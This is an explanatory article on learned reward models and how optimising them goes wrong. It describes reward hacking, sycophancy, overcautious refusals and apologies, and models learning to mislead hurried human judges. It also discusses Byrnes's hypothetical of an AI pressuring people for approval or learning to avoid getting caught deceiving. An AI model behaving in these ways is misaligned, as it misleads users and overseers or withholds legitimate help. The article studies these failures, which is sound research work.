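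The table also shows why the choice of penalty matters. Between strengths of 100 and 200, the KL divergence rises by a factor of 2.5 and the chi-squared divergence by a factor of 8. A policy that always produces an output with base probability $p$ has a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$ and a chi-squared divergence of $1/p - 1$. For a one-in-a-million output, these are about 14 and about a million. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for a chi-squared penalty for this kind of reason. They also argue for applying it to the states and actions a policy visits, since small changes at each step can lead a robot somewhere entirely new.

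Engineers can't calculate the correlation exactly without the true reward, but they can estimate it by having people carefully judge a sample of the base policy's behaviour. The sample may, however, miss the behaviour that matters. If the rare answer appeared once in every 10,000 responses, a sample of a few hundred would probably not contain it, and the reward would look perfect.

Correlation can also disappear during training. Under the formula for the three answers, the rate at which expected acceptability changes with the strength of optimisation equals the covariance between reward and acceptability under the current policy. This covariance, which has the same sign as the correlation, is positive at first, reaches zero when expected acceptability peaks, and is negative afterwards, when the policy produces almost only the good and rare answers. In the railway example, if all four settings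 start out equally likely, the covariance is slightly negative from the beginning, so the expected value to people falls immediately, from 0.50 to 0.49 at a strength of 1 and to 0.26 at a strength of 10.

So a reward that was accurate for the base policy needs checking again on the behaviour that training has produced. The backflip experiment did something like this by collecting new comparisons while the policy trained.

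### Whether a trained policy pursues reward at all

The formulas above describe the best policy for a given reward and penalty. A trained policy may be quite different, and researchers disagree about how closely to expect the two to match.

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward in training is a signal that strengthens whatever computations led up to it, and shouldn't be thought of as something the trained system wants. A robot that gets reward after gentle washes may learn habits such as moving slowly and easing off near a bruise, without representing the reward at all. If it has such habits, it has no reason to look for an absurd behaviour just because that behaviour would score highly.

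This fits the three answers, because training by trial and error can strengthen the rare answer only if the chatbot sometimes gives it. At a base probability of 2%, the rare answer comes up about 20 times in 1,000 answers. At one in a billion, it would probably never come up, and training would settle on the good answer even though the rare one scores higher. Many proxies that are harmful in the theorems would be harmless in training for the same reason.

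Steven Byrnes expects this protection to fail for more capable systems. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he considers a hypothetical future AI system that learns in a roughly brain-like way. One learning process improves its picture of the world and finds plans, while another adjusts its motivations to predict reward more accurately. The longer the second process runs, the more closely the motivations fit the reward, including its mistakes. For example, if human approval is part of the reward, the system might pressure people to approve, a plan it could reach by reasoning without having stumbled on it before.

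Byrnes doesn't think motivation and reward must coincide. He avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, although he might well find smoking rewarding if he tried it. An AI system could likewise avoid experiences that would change its motivations. He thinks this is good if the existing motivations are good, and bad if it prevents people from correcting faulty ones. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what continued training does by default, and about whether foresight will lead a system towards the reward's mistakes or help it avoid them.

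Ceasing to adjust a system's motivations at some point could prevent too close a fit, but Byrnes thinks that stopping everything after a fixed time is too crude, because the system may learn the wrong motivation first. It could learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", since people's annoyance follows directly from catching the deception. A care robot might similarly learn to avoid complaints before it learns to avoid causing pain, and someone who can't easily speak may be in pain without complaining.

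He sees more promise in stopping only some adjustments. In his account of human compassion, people learn to recognise suffering mainly when others are physically present, and they don't unlearn it when the others are gone. That may explain why most people don't gradually learn to mistreat absent friends, even when nobody would find out.

But stopping early is also risky. A system's final motivations may depend on the order in which it learned things. A motivation such as "promote human flourishing" also has to apply to situations unlike anything in training, where different parts of the concept may conflict. Byrnes worries that a system without human-like social instincts would extend the concept badly. One commenter replied that current language models already seem able to reason about fairly unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions learned from text and later training. Byrnes offers no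 solution, and likens the choice between too much adjustment and too little to "pick your poison".

He also regards the KL penalty as a separate matter, because it keeps behaviour near what people have already seen, and he is concerned with systems that must act in new ways to be useful. A robot that washes people's arms has little need to do that. The more pressing question for it is whether ordinary trial and error will find a rough or careless wash that scores well, which depends on what the robot tries during training as well as on the reward.

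## What has gone wrong when learned rewards were optimised

In some experiments that optimised a learned reward, behaviour improved at first and then got worse, much as it did for the chatbot with three answers. In others, the trained policy was bad even though the reward had predicted nearly all the choices it was tested on. The problem can come from the comparisons, the way the reward model generalises from them, or the training method, and many studies can't fully separate these causes.

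### Overoptimisation measured with a model in place of people

Measuring how the true reward changes during optimisation requires many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, from the InstructGPT project, had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. The team trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

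The researchers optimised the proxy reward with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$ selection, which samples $n$ responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ from the base policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and about 10 for $n = 60{,}000$.

In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold reward starts at zero, these formulas fit the curves:

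$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ the later losses. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25 for best-of-$n$. The gold reward then peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. The gain falls to zero at $d = 4$, which would take about 24 million responses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results when they tried 60,000.

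Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the decline. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same spread. Responses that score 2 points above the mean on the proxy then average 1 point above the mean on the gold model. Optimising the proxy would raise the gold reward by half as much as the proxy reward, so the gold reward would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

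Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed with the size of the proxy, but $\beta$ fell steadily. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones did not. The larger of the two policies tested reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller.

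Gao and colleagues found that the usual KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at any given divergence. It only made training settle sooner, so stopping early would have worked as well. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

The main limitation is that the gold model is itself a learned reward, so the experiment counts an answer as good if the gold model scores it highly, even if people would dislike it. The gold model and the proxies were also built from the same family of language models, so they may share mistakes that people wouldn't make. But *Learning to summarize from human feedback* had already found a similar rise and fall in 2020 with human labellers, who liked summaries better after moderate optimisation but less after strong optimisation. The pattern therefore doesn't occur only when a model is the judge.

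### Later versions of the experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in direct preference optimisation and related methods, which don't train a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods when the share of responses that GPT-4 preferred to a reference answer replaced the gold reward.

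Gao and colleagues had no neat formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward that each could reach. With $M$ comparisons, the peak closely followed

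$$\text{peak gain} = a + b\sqrt{\log M}$$

Under this formula, the peak improves very slowly with more comparisons. If going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 improves it by some amount, getting the same improvement again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

The formula rests on the fact that a set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses, so it can at most help pick out the best of those. If quality follows a normal curve, the expected quality of the best of many responses grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The same reasoning suggests that the KL divergence should grow with $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons justify raising it by about 2.3. Optimising to a lower divergence wastes some of the data, and optimising to a higher one risks exploiting errors in the proxy.

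For the smallest proxy, the formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peaks. A formula with $\log M$ and no square root accounted for 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but a formula proportional to $M$ accounted for only 57%. The fit was a little worse when label noise reversed a third of the choices. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted responses the base policy had already written instead of training a new policy.

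*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a policy against a learned reward. The policy's scores on MindEval, a separate benchmark, rose and then fell while its learned reward kept rising. The same thing happened with a reward model retrained to resist the tricks the policy had found.

### A robot that moved the spoon behind the patient's head

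In the experiments above, optimisation helped before it did harm. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found rewards that predicted choices very well but trained poor policies. They used three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm's tip to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. The last two come from Assistive Gym, the simulator with the bathing task described earlier.

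Each task had a known true reward. A program used it to compare recordings of good and bad attempts, so the labels contained no mistakes. The researchers fitted a reward to 52,326 comparisons and tested it on 1,770 others. They trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Test choices predicted | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
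|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Reinforcement learning had succeeded in optimising the learned reward. In every task, that reward gave a higher score to the policy trained on it than to the successful policy. In the feeding task, the scores were 277 and 124 respectively.

The feeding reward depended on whether the spoon was in front of or behind the mouth, when it should have depended only on how far away the spoon was. For example, the spoon's position would be 10 when it was 10 centimetres in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth, and −10 when it was 10 centimetres behind. Nearly all the recorded spoons approached from the front, so a lower number meant a better attempt. The learned reward therefore kept rising as the number fell below 0, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the head and sometimes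 past it.

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Speed correlated slightly with success in the recordings and had a small positive weight in the reward. If that weight were 0.01, a speed of 10 would add only 0.1 to the reward, which would rarely change a predicted choice, but a speed of 1,000 would add 10. When the researchers removed inputs that were irrelevant to the true reward, such as the arm's joint angles and speeds, the robot did much better.

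The scratching reward gave too much weight to the movements of two joints, and the robot waved the end of its arm in circles near the itch. More comparisons and a larger reward model didn't fix this, but adding an input that indicated whether a scratch had just happened helped. The reward model's existing inputs, including the force and position of the last contact, were enough to determine this, but it never learned to combine them. Gentleness depends on several measurements at once, so it could be hard to learn for the same reason.

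Missing information did even more damage. In a separate test of the feeding task, a robot trained with a reward model given all the relevant information succeeded 97% of the time. When the reward model had no information about the food, the robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth, but it spilled the food and succeeded 4% of the time. Leaving contact force out of the input to a care robot's reward model could have a similar effect.

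Errors in the labels made the results worse, and the usual check, which tests how well a reward predicts choices held out from training, didn't reveal this. One reward that predicted 99.5% of those choices trained a worse policy than another that predicted 98.5%. The researchers also tried penalising the policy for departing from the recorded behaviour, but the robot exploited the combined reward too, and performance dropped further.

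With perfect labels, the failure came from the choice of recordings together with the way a small neural network generalised from them. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed, because a different network might have learned the right distance from the same recordings. Tien and colleagues also collected their comparisons before training began. In the backflip experiment, people kept comparing new attempts, so they could have rejected a spinning arm as soon as it appeared.

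### Length, apologies and goblins

Language models have failures similar to the spinning arm, and the best documented is a bias towards length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained language models with a reward for length alone and reproduced most of the improvement that a learned reward had brought. People do often prefer a longer answer because it contains more, so the bias starts from a real preference. The Chatbot Arena votes discussed earlier suggest that much of the bias is already present in people's choices.

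Some biases in reward models have persisted despite several years of attempts to remove them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models, including the best available. It still found problems with length, flattery and overconfidence, along with newer ones, such as a bias towards the style of particular language models.

Correcting for length bias can cause other problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with two ways of making reward models less sensitive to length. Both more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. It also argues that a correction for length can redirect optimisation towards other features that correlate with quality, most likely agreement with the user and a confident tone. In the 2024 experiments on direct methods, a correction for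 length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

Layout and wording can also mislead a reward model. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) list formatting, emojis and certain short phrases among the features that policies exploit to raise their reward. They trace the problem to reward models that stay fixed while the policy changes.

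Apologies may be another such feature. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for superficial clues in RewardBench 2, a collection of human preference data for testing reward models. Among the safety questions, an apologetic refusal almost perfectly predicted a response's label. People may have chosen those responses because refusing was right, but a model trained on similar data could learn to reward "I'm sorry" instead. This analysis covered only the data, so it didn't show whether any reward model had learned this.

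RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, a set of course notes, lists stock phrases, hedging, excessive apology and needless refusals among the habits of early overoptimised chatbots. An example of a needless refusal is declining to help a programmer "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives examples of optimised models that apologise and refuse too readily, and of others that pad their answers.

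A reward can favour particular words. Mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* explains that one reward signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures than to similar answers that didn't.

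The goblins also appeared in answers where nobody had asked for a nerdy style. OpenAI's explanation is that later training can reinforce a rewarded quirk when the model's outputs are reused as training data. *Where the goblins came from* reports that OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered out training data with creature words. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it had the habit too. OpenAI doesn't say whether people's comparisons or something else produced the faulty signal, so it is unclear whether anybody ever preferred the goblins.

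### Agreeing with the user

Flattery can be hard to spot because the person being flattered may enjoy it. Researchers call a language model sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five chatbots of the time and looked for its cause in a public dataset of human comparisons between responses. Whether a response matched the user's beliefs was among the features that best predicted which response people preferred, as *Reward Bias Substitution* also notes. The reward model also sometimes scored a sycophantic answer higher than a truthful one.

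This makes people's choices a likely cause, but not the only one. When Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against a reward model, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The language model was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so its earlier training must have contributed.

Newer reward models also favour answers that match the user's opinion, though to a smaller degree. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions for which the model scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no opinion, then added a suggestion from the user. All five shifted significantly towards the suggestion, although the four newer models did much better than the oldest. Simple ignorance doesn't explain the shift, because the models had favoured the correct answer before the suggestion was added.

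Clear written principles against sycophancy don't necessarily stop a learned reward from favouring it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), language models compared responses using Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The researchers fitted a reward to each model's choices, with a visible weight for each kind of behaviour. The weight on sycophancy was positive for Google's Gemma, near zero for Qwen, and negative for GPT-OSS. The comparisons were at fault, and the result depended on which model made them. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could change it, and a stronger penalty reduced the difference between the ratings that a piece of writing got from users who said they liked it and users who said they didn't.

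In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It believed that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

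A signal can be useful at a low weight and harmful at a higher one. Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than an honest one on the main reward and 3 points higher on the thumbs-up/thumbs-down reward. If the thumbs reward has a weight of $w$ and the main reward $1 - w$, the flattering answer's combined score minus the honest one's is $3w - 2(1 - w)$, or $5w - 2$. The honest answer therefore scores higher at a weight of 0.3, but the flattering one scores higher at 0.5, although neither reward has changed.

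OpenAI's account of its own failure doesn't establish how much the thumbs signal contributed, because it gives no results for the same update without that signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. The company's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the failure in combination.

Recent chatbots often stay polite without giving in. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how models respond when a user disputes something they have said. On average, 85% of responses validated the user and 33% apologised. But 59% of the responses with an apology maintained the original claim, compared with 68% of the others, so apologising was only weakly related to backing down. The study didn't trace these habits to any reward, but its results suggest that counting apologies or kind words is a poor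 way to measure sycophancy.

### Convincing answers that are wrong

People who reward flattery may know that the answer is flattering. The problem is more serious when they reward an answer because they wrongly believe it is correct. Christiano and colleagues found an early example in their work on learning from human comparisons, which Gao and colleagues also mention. A robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp a ball instead learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

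In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same thing happens with text. They trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was right. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could check the judges as well as the models.

After training, people approved of the answers more often, but the answers were not correct any more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, to argue consistently for false conclusions, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) cites this work as an example of training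 that makes answers more convincing but not more accurate.

The failure was presumably due in part to the judges' lack of time, but people who compare responses for a living usually have limited time too. Collecting more comparisons is especially unlikely to correct it, because a reward model that perfectly predicted what hurried people approve of would still reward convincing mistakes. Gao and colleagues' experiment could not have detected this failure, because it treated the gold model's judgement as the truth.

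Video of a care robot could mislead the people judging it in the same way as video of the hand in front of the camera. If the robot's arm hides the point of contact, they may approve of a wash that hurts the person being washed.

### Separating the reward model from the optimiser

A learned reward can go wrong for reasons other than people's choices. Engineers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that it keeps some of that model's values. They tested ten reward models with lists of words that psychologists associate with different values. Those built from Meta's Llama tended to give higher scores to words about agency, such as achievement and independence, while those built from Gemma gave higher scores to words about communion, such as affection and belonging.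 The difference persisted when the models were fitted to the same comparisons with the same procedure, so the comparisons can't have caused it.

Researchers can isolate the effect of the optimiser by keeping the reward fixed and changing the training method. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, using models that answer questions about images. Their deliberately bad reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. They compared three standard algorithms, which differ in how they turn the scores of several responses into a change in the policy. A much larger model judged how often the trained models exploited the reward.

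| Algorithm | Smallest model (2 billion parameters) | Largest model in this test (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 67% | 46% |
| GRPO | 48–53% at every size | 48–53% at every size |
| RLOO | 67–68% at every size | 67–68% at every size |

The choice of algorithm affected how much damage the reward did, and the ranking of the algorithms changed with model size, but none made the reward safe. Slower learning seems to have protected GRPO, but it might be a disadvantage with a good reward.

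Yao and colleagues also checked whether training had created the failures or left existing ones in place. They used a less extreme reward that still encouraged refusals and looked at the responses that had gained reward through training. In several settings, exploits were more common among these than among all responses, so training was producing them. The rewards in these experiments were automatic rules, not functions fitted to comparisons, so the results are evidence about optimisation, not about how often preference learning goes wrong.

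Whether training exploits a flaw in the reward also depends on what the policy happens to try, as with the chatbot's rare answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in a reward, and training exploited some of them but not two that rewarded rare behaviours.

### Improvements that people confirmed

Learned rewards have also improved behaviour in ways people could verify. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on a learned reward to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model about ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. In the same project, stronger optimisation eventually made summaries worse, so the improvement depended on stopping at a suitable point.

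The people who judge a trained model are often the ones who supplied the comparisons used to train it, so the model may have learned only their particular tastes. Ouyang and colleagues checked this by having labellers who had produced none of the training data compare InstructGPT's responses with GPT-3's. These labellers preferred InstructGPT's responses at about the same rate as the original labellers did.

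On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up facts about 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT had first learned from responses written by people, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the learned reward. But optimising the reward didn't prevent a large improvement in accuracy on tasks where people could check the answer against the text.

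## How to test a learned reward before relying on it

People confirmed InstructGPT's improvements by judging the trained model. By that stage, the reward has already shaped the policy, so engineers also want to test the reward itself. Usually they set aside some of the comparisons, fit the reward to the rest, and count how often it scores the behaviour people chose higher in the held-out pairs. The reward used to train a robot that moved a spoon behind the patient's head scored 97.6% on this test.

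### Accuracy on familiar behaviour

The comparison pairs that engineers hold out for testing come from the same recordings as the pairs they train on. Accuracy on the held-out pairs therefore measures only how well the reward ranks behaviour similar to those recordings, but optimisation can produce high-scoring behaviour unlike any of them. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on different mixtures of comparisons, then tested each model on responses from a public dataset and on responses generated by the policy they were about to train.

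| Training comparisons that used the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the public dataset | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| Half | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| All | 63.0% | 66.0% |

Someone who relied on the public dataset would choose the first model, although it does only slightly better than chance on the responses it will have to score. Models of this kind trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Testing on the policy's own responses is better, but those responses change during training.

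Engineers can also train a policy on the reward and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this test can mislead. Suppose a person ranks a thorough wash first, a light wipe second and a rough scrub last, but the learned reward swaps the last two. The reward looks fine while the robot can give thorough washes. If the soap runs out and a thorough wash becomes impossible, the robot will choose a rough scrub over the light wipe the person prefers. A good reward can also look bad if training fails to optimise it.

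### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Comparing two rewards directly avoids both problems, but their raw numbers can differ without any effect on behaviour. Gleave and colleagues' method, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), removes some of these harmless differences first. It takes in two rewards and a sample of steps, and replaces each reward with a standardised version:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

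The capital letters stand for random states and actions. The formula adds the average reward available from the state where the step ends and subtracts the average from the state where it starts. If an engineer adds a bonus for reaching a state and an equal penalty for leaving it, the average reward from that state falls by the same amount, so the bonus cancels out.

Suppose a patch of skin is either dirty or clean. One reward gives 1 whenever the patch ends a step clean. Another adds a bonus of 2 for cleaning it and takes the bonus back if the patch gets dirty again. With no discounting and both states equally likely, the two rewards become identical:

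| Step | First reward | With the bonus | Either one, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays dirty | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Dirty to clean | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Clean to dirty | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Stays clean | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the standardised rewards over the sample and converts it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The correlation ignores differences of scale. Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones about 0.71 and opposite ones 1. Without standardising, the two rewards in the table would have a distance of 0.29.

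A small distance limits how much true return a person can lose if the robot follows the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one. Gleave and colleagues prove that

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert}{1-\gamma} \times \text{distance}$$

where $\lVert R\rVert$ is the typical size of the true reward. $K$ is the largest factor by which any step is more common under either of those policies than in the sample. The bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $K = 10$ and a distance of 0.01, it allows a loss of 16 times the typical reward, whereas a robot that collected a typical reward at every step would have a return of only 10.

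If the sample leaves out steps that the optimised policy takes, there is no guarantee. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward called Mirage, which they built for a maze task. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the real goal.

| Reward | Distance, sample from random behaviour | Distance, sample from expert behaviour | Distance, mixed sample | True return after training |
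|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

A policy trained on the true reward scored −5.2. On the random and expert samples, Mirage looks better than a reward that trained a nearly perfect policy. The mixed sample reveals Mirage's flaw because the expert gets around the wall and the random movements then stray from the goal.

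EPIC also scores steps that can't happen, such as a washing hand jumping instantly from wrist to shoulder, because it draws the states at each end of a step independently. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward gives inaccurate values for such steps because it wasn't trained on them.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) presents a family of distances between rewards that take the environment into account and ignore shifts of reward between chance outcomes that leave an action's average unchanged. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. If the learned reward ranks policy B at least as high as policy A, switching from A to B can lower the true return by at most a fixed multiple of the distance, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst true returns. This bound covers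 half-trained policies as well as optimal ones. There is also always some pair of policies for which the switch lowers the true return by at least a smaller multiple of the distance, so a large distance always reflects a real disagreement about policies.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and the loss from optimising the wrong reward was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC. Estimates are much rougher in continuous tasks. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated STARC distance was 0.90 for rewards that should be 0 apart and 1.71 for opposite rewards, which should be 2 apart. The estimates ranked the five rewards tested correctly, but an engineer couldn't have used 0.90 to decide whether a reward was safe. A STARC distance also applies only to the environment it was computed for, so a robot that visits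 many homes would need many such distances.

The main obstacle to using either method is the need for a reference reward. Simulated benchmarks have one, but the person being washed can't supply theirs. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different techniques and trusting the largest group that agrees. This helps against chance errors in fitting, but not against mistakes the rewards share. Ten rewards learned from silent video could all agree and all miss how hard the hand presses.

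### Agreement with a person's ranking

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, use a measure that needs only a person's choices. It takes in pairs of whole attempts, the person's preference in each pair, and a reward with its discount rate. It computes which attempt in each pair has the higher return and compares the answers with the person's:

$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

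$P$ counts the pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and $Q$ those on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ pairs tied only for the person. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. If a reward agrees with the person on seven pairs of washes, disagrees on one and gives equal returns in two that the person does rank, the coefficient is $6/\sqrt{10 \times 8}$, or 0.67.

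Without ties, the coefficient is accuracy on a different scale, where 80% agreement becomes 0.6. Like accuracy, it only measures agreement on the behaviour being tested, so engineers have to test a wide range of behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues did this by recording the behaviour of systems trained on many different rewards, some of them bad.

In their user study, 11 experienced practitioners set eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. The weights had to match the preferences of an expert, who was one of the researchers. Everyone could see the returns their weights gave to each recorded landing, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. People who saw the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload.

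The researchers report both differences as statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. With five people, a mean of 20% and a standard error of 20 points are possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. The study is evidence that the coefficient helps people write rewards, but it doesn't show how high the coefficient must be before a reward is safe to optimise.

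The team also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. For Hopper, the one-legged robot, policies trained on these rewards had an average return of 1,011, about the same as with the usual loss (991) and far below the 2,540 that the true reward produced. People may have been judging something other than the true reward, but the gap is a reason not to treat agreement as sufficient. Anyone who trains on the coefficient also needs new comparisons for testing.

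Muslimani and colleagues did study manner in one experiment, learning separate rewards for aggressive and timid driving in a racing game from 118 comparisons. The trained drivers differed clearly in how often they collided, overtook and left the track. But the comparisons followed listed indicators such as collisions, so somebody had already written down what each manner involved.

### Training a new policy on the finished reward

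In the backflip experiment, people corrected the reward only in situations the policy reached, and a policy that already behaves well may never reach the situations where the reward is wrong. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues test for this by freezing the finished reward, training a new policy on it from a random start, and comparing the true returns of the new and original policies.

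McKinney and colleagues worked mainly with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and generated comparisons from its known reward. When they trained the first policy for longer between rounds of comparisons, it ran better, but new policies trained on the resulting learned reward ran worse. With the longer training, nearly all the comparisons were between good attempts, so they suspect the learned reward was a poor guide for policies that were just starting to train.

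A second task used two rooms joined by a doorway, with reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the data contained little about the outer room, and some reward networks gave it high scores by accident. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many earned close to nothing. Averaging five reward networks removed the failures, because the networks rarely gave accidental high scores in the same places. The original policies did about equally well with one network or five, so watching them wouldn't have revealed the problem.

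Gleave and colleagues had found a more extreme case with rewards learned from demonstrations of the maze task. Two policies trained alongside their rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the same rewards scored −27 and −31.

Engineers who want only the policy can keep it and discard the reward, as McKinney and colleagues acknowledge. The test matters when engineers plan to reuse the reward for a new robot, a better algorithm or another home. Passing it shows that the reward can guide one kind of learner in one environment, but someone still has to judge whether the result is good. A care robot that starts from random movements should do this training in a simulator or on a dummy arm.

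### Benchmarks for language models

Few teams can afford to train a language model on every candidate reward, so they rely on benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers. In most areas, the reward model must give its highest score to the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. For questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, it must score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one correct answer over another. The best model at publication averaged 84% but scored only 66% on precise instructions.

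A benchmark score is useful if it predicts what happens when the reward is used. It did so for best-of-16 selection, where the scores of 113 reward models had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on other tasks. When Malik and colleagues tested 17 reward models in reinforcement learning, very low scores predicted poor results, but models scoring anywhere from 50 to 69 trained about equally good policies.

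Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. They had been built from a different version of the language model than the policy, although both versions came from the same Meta model. Malik and colleagues therefore advise engineers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of downloading the reward model.

Other benchmarks report mixed results:

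- *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse trained policies.
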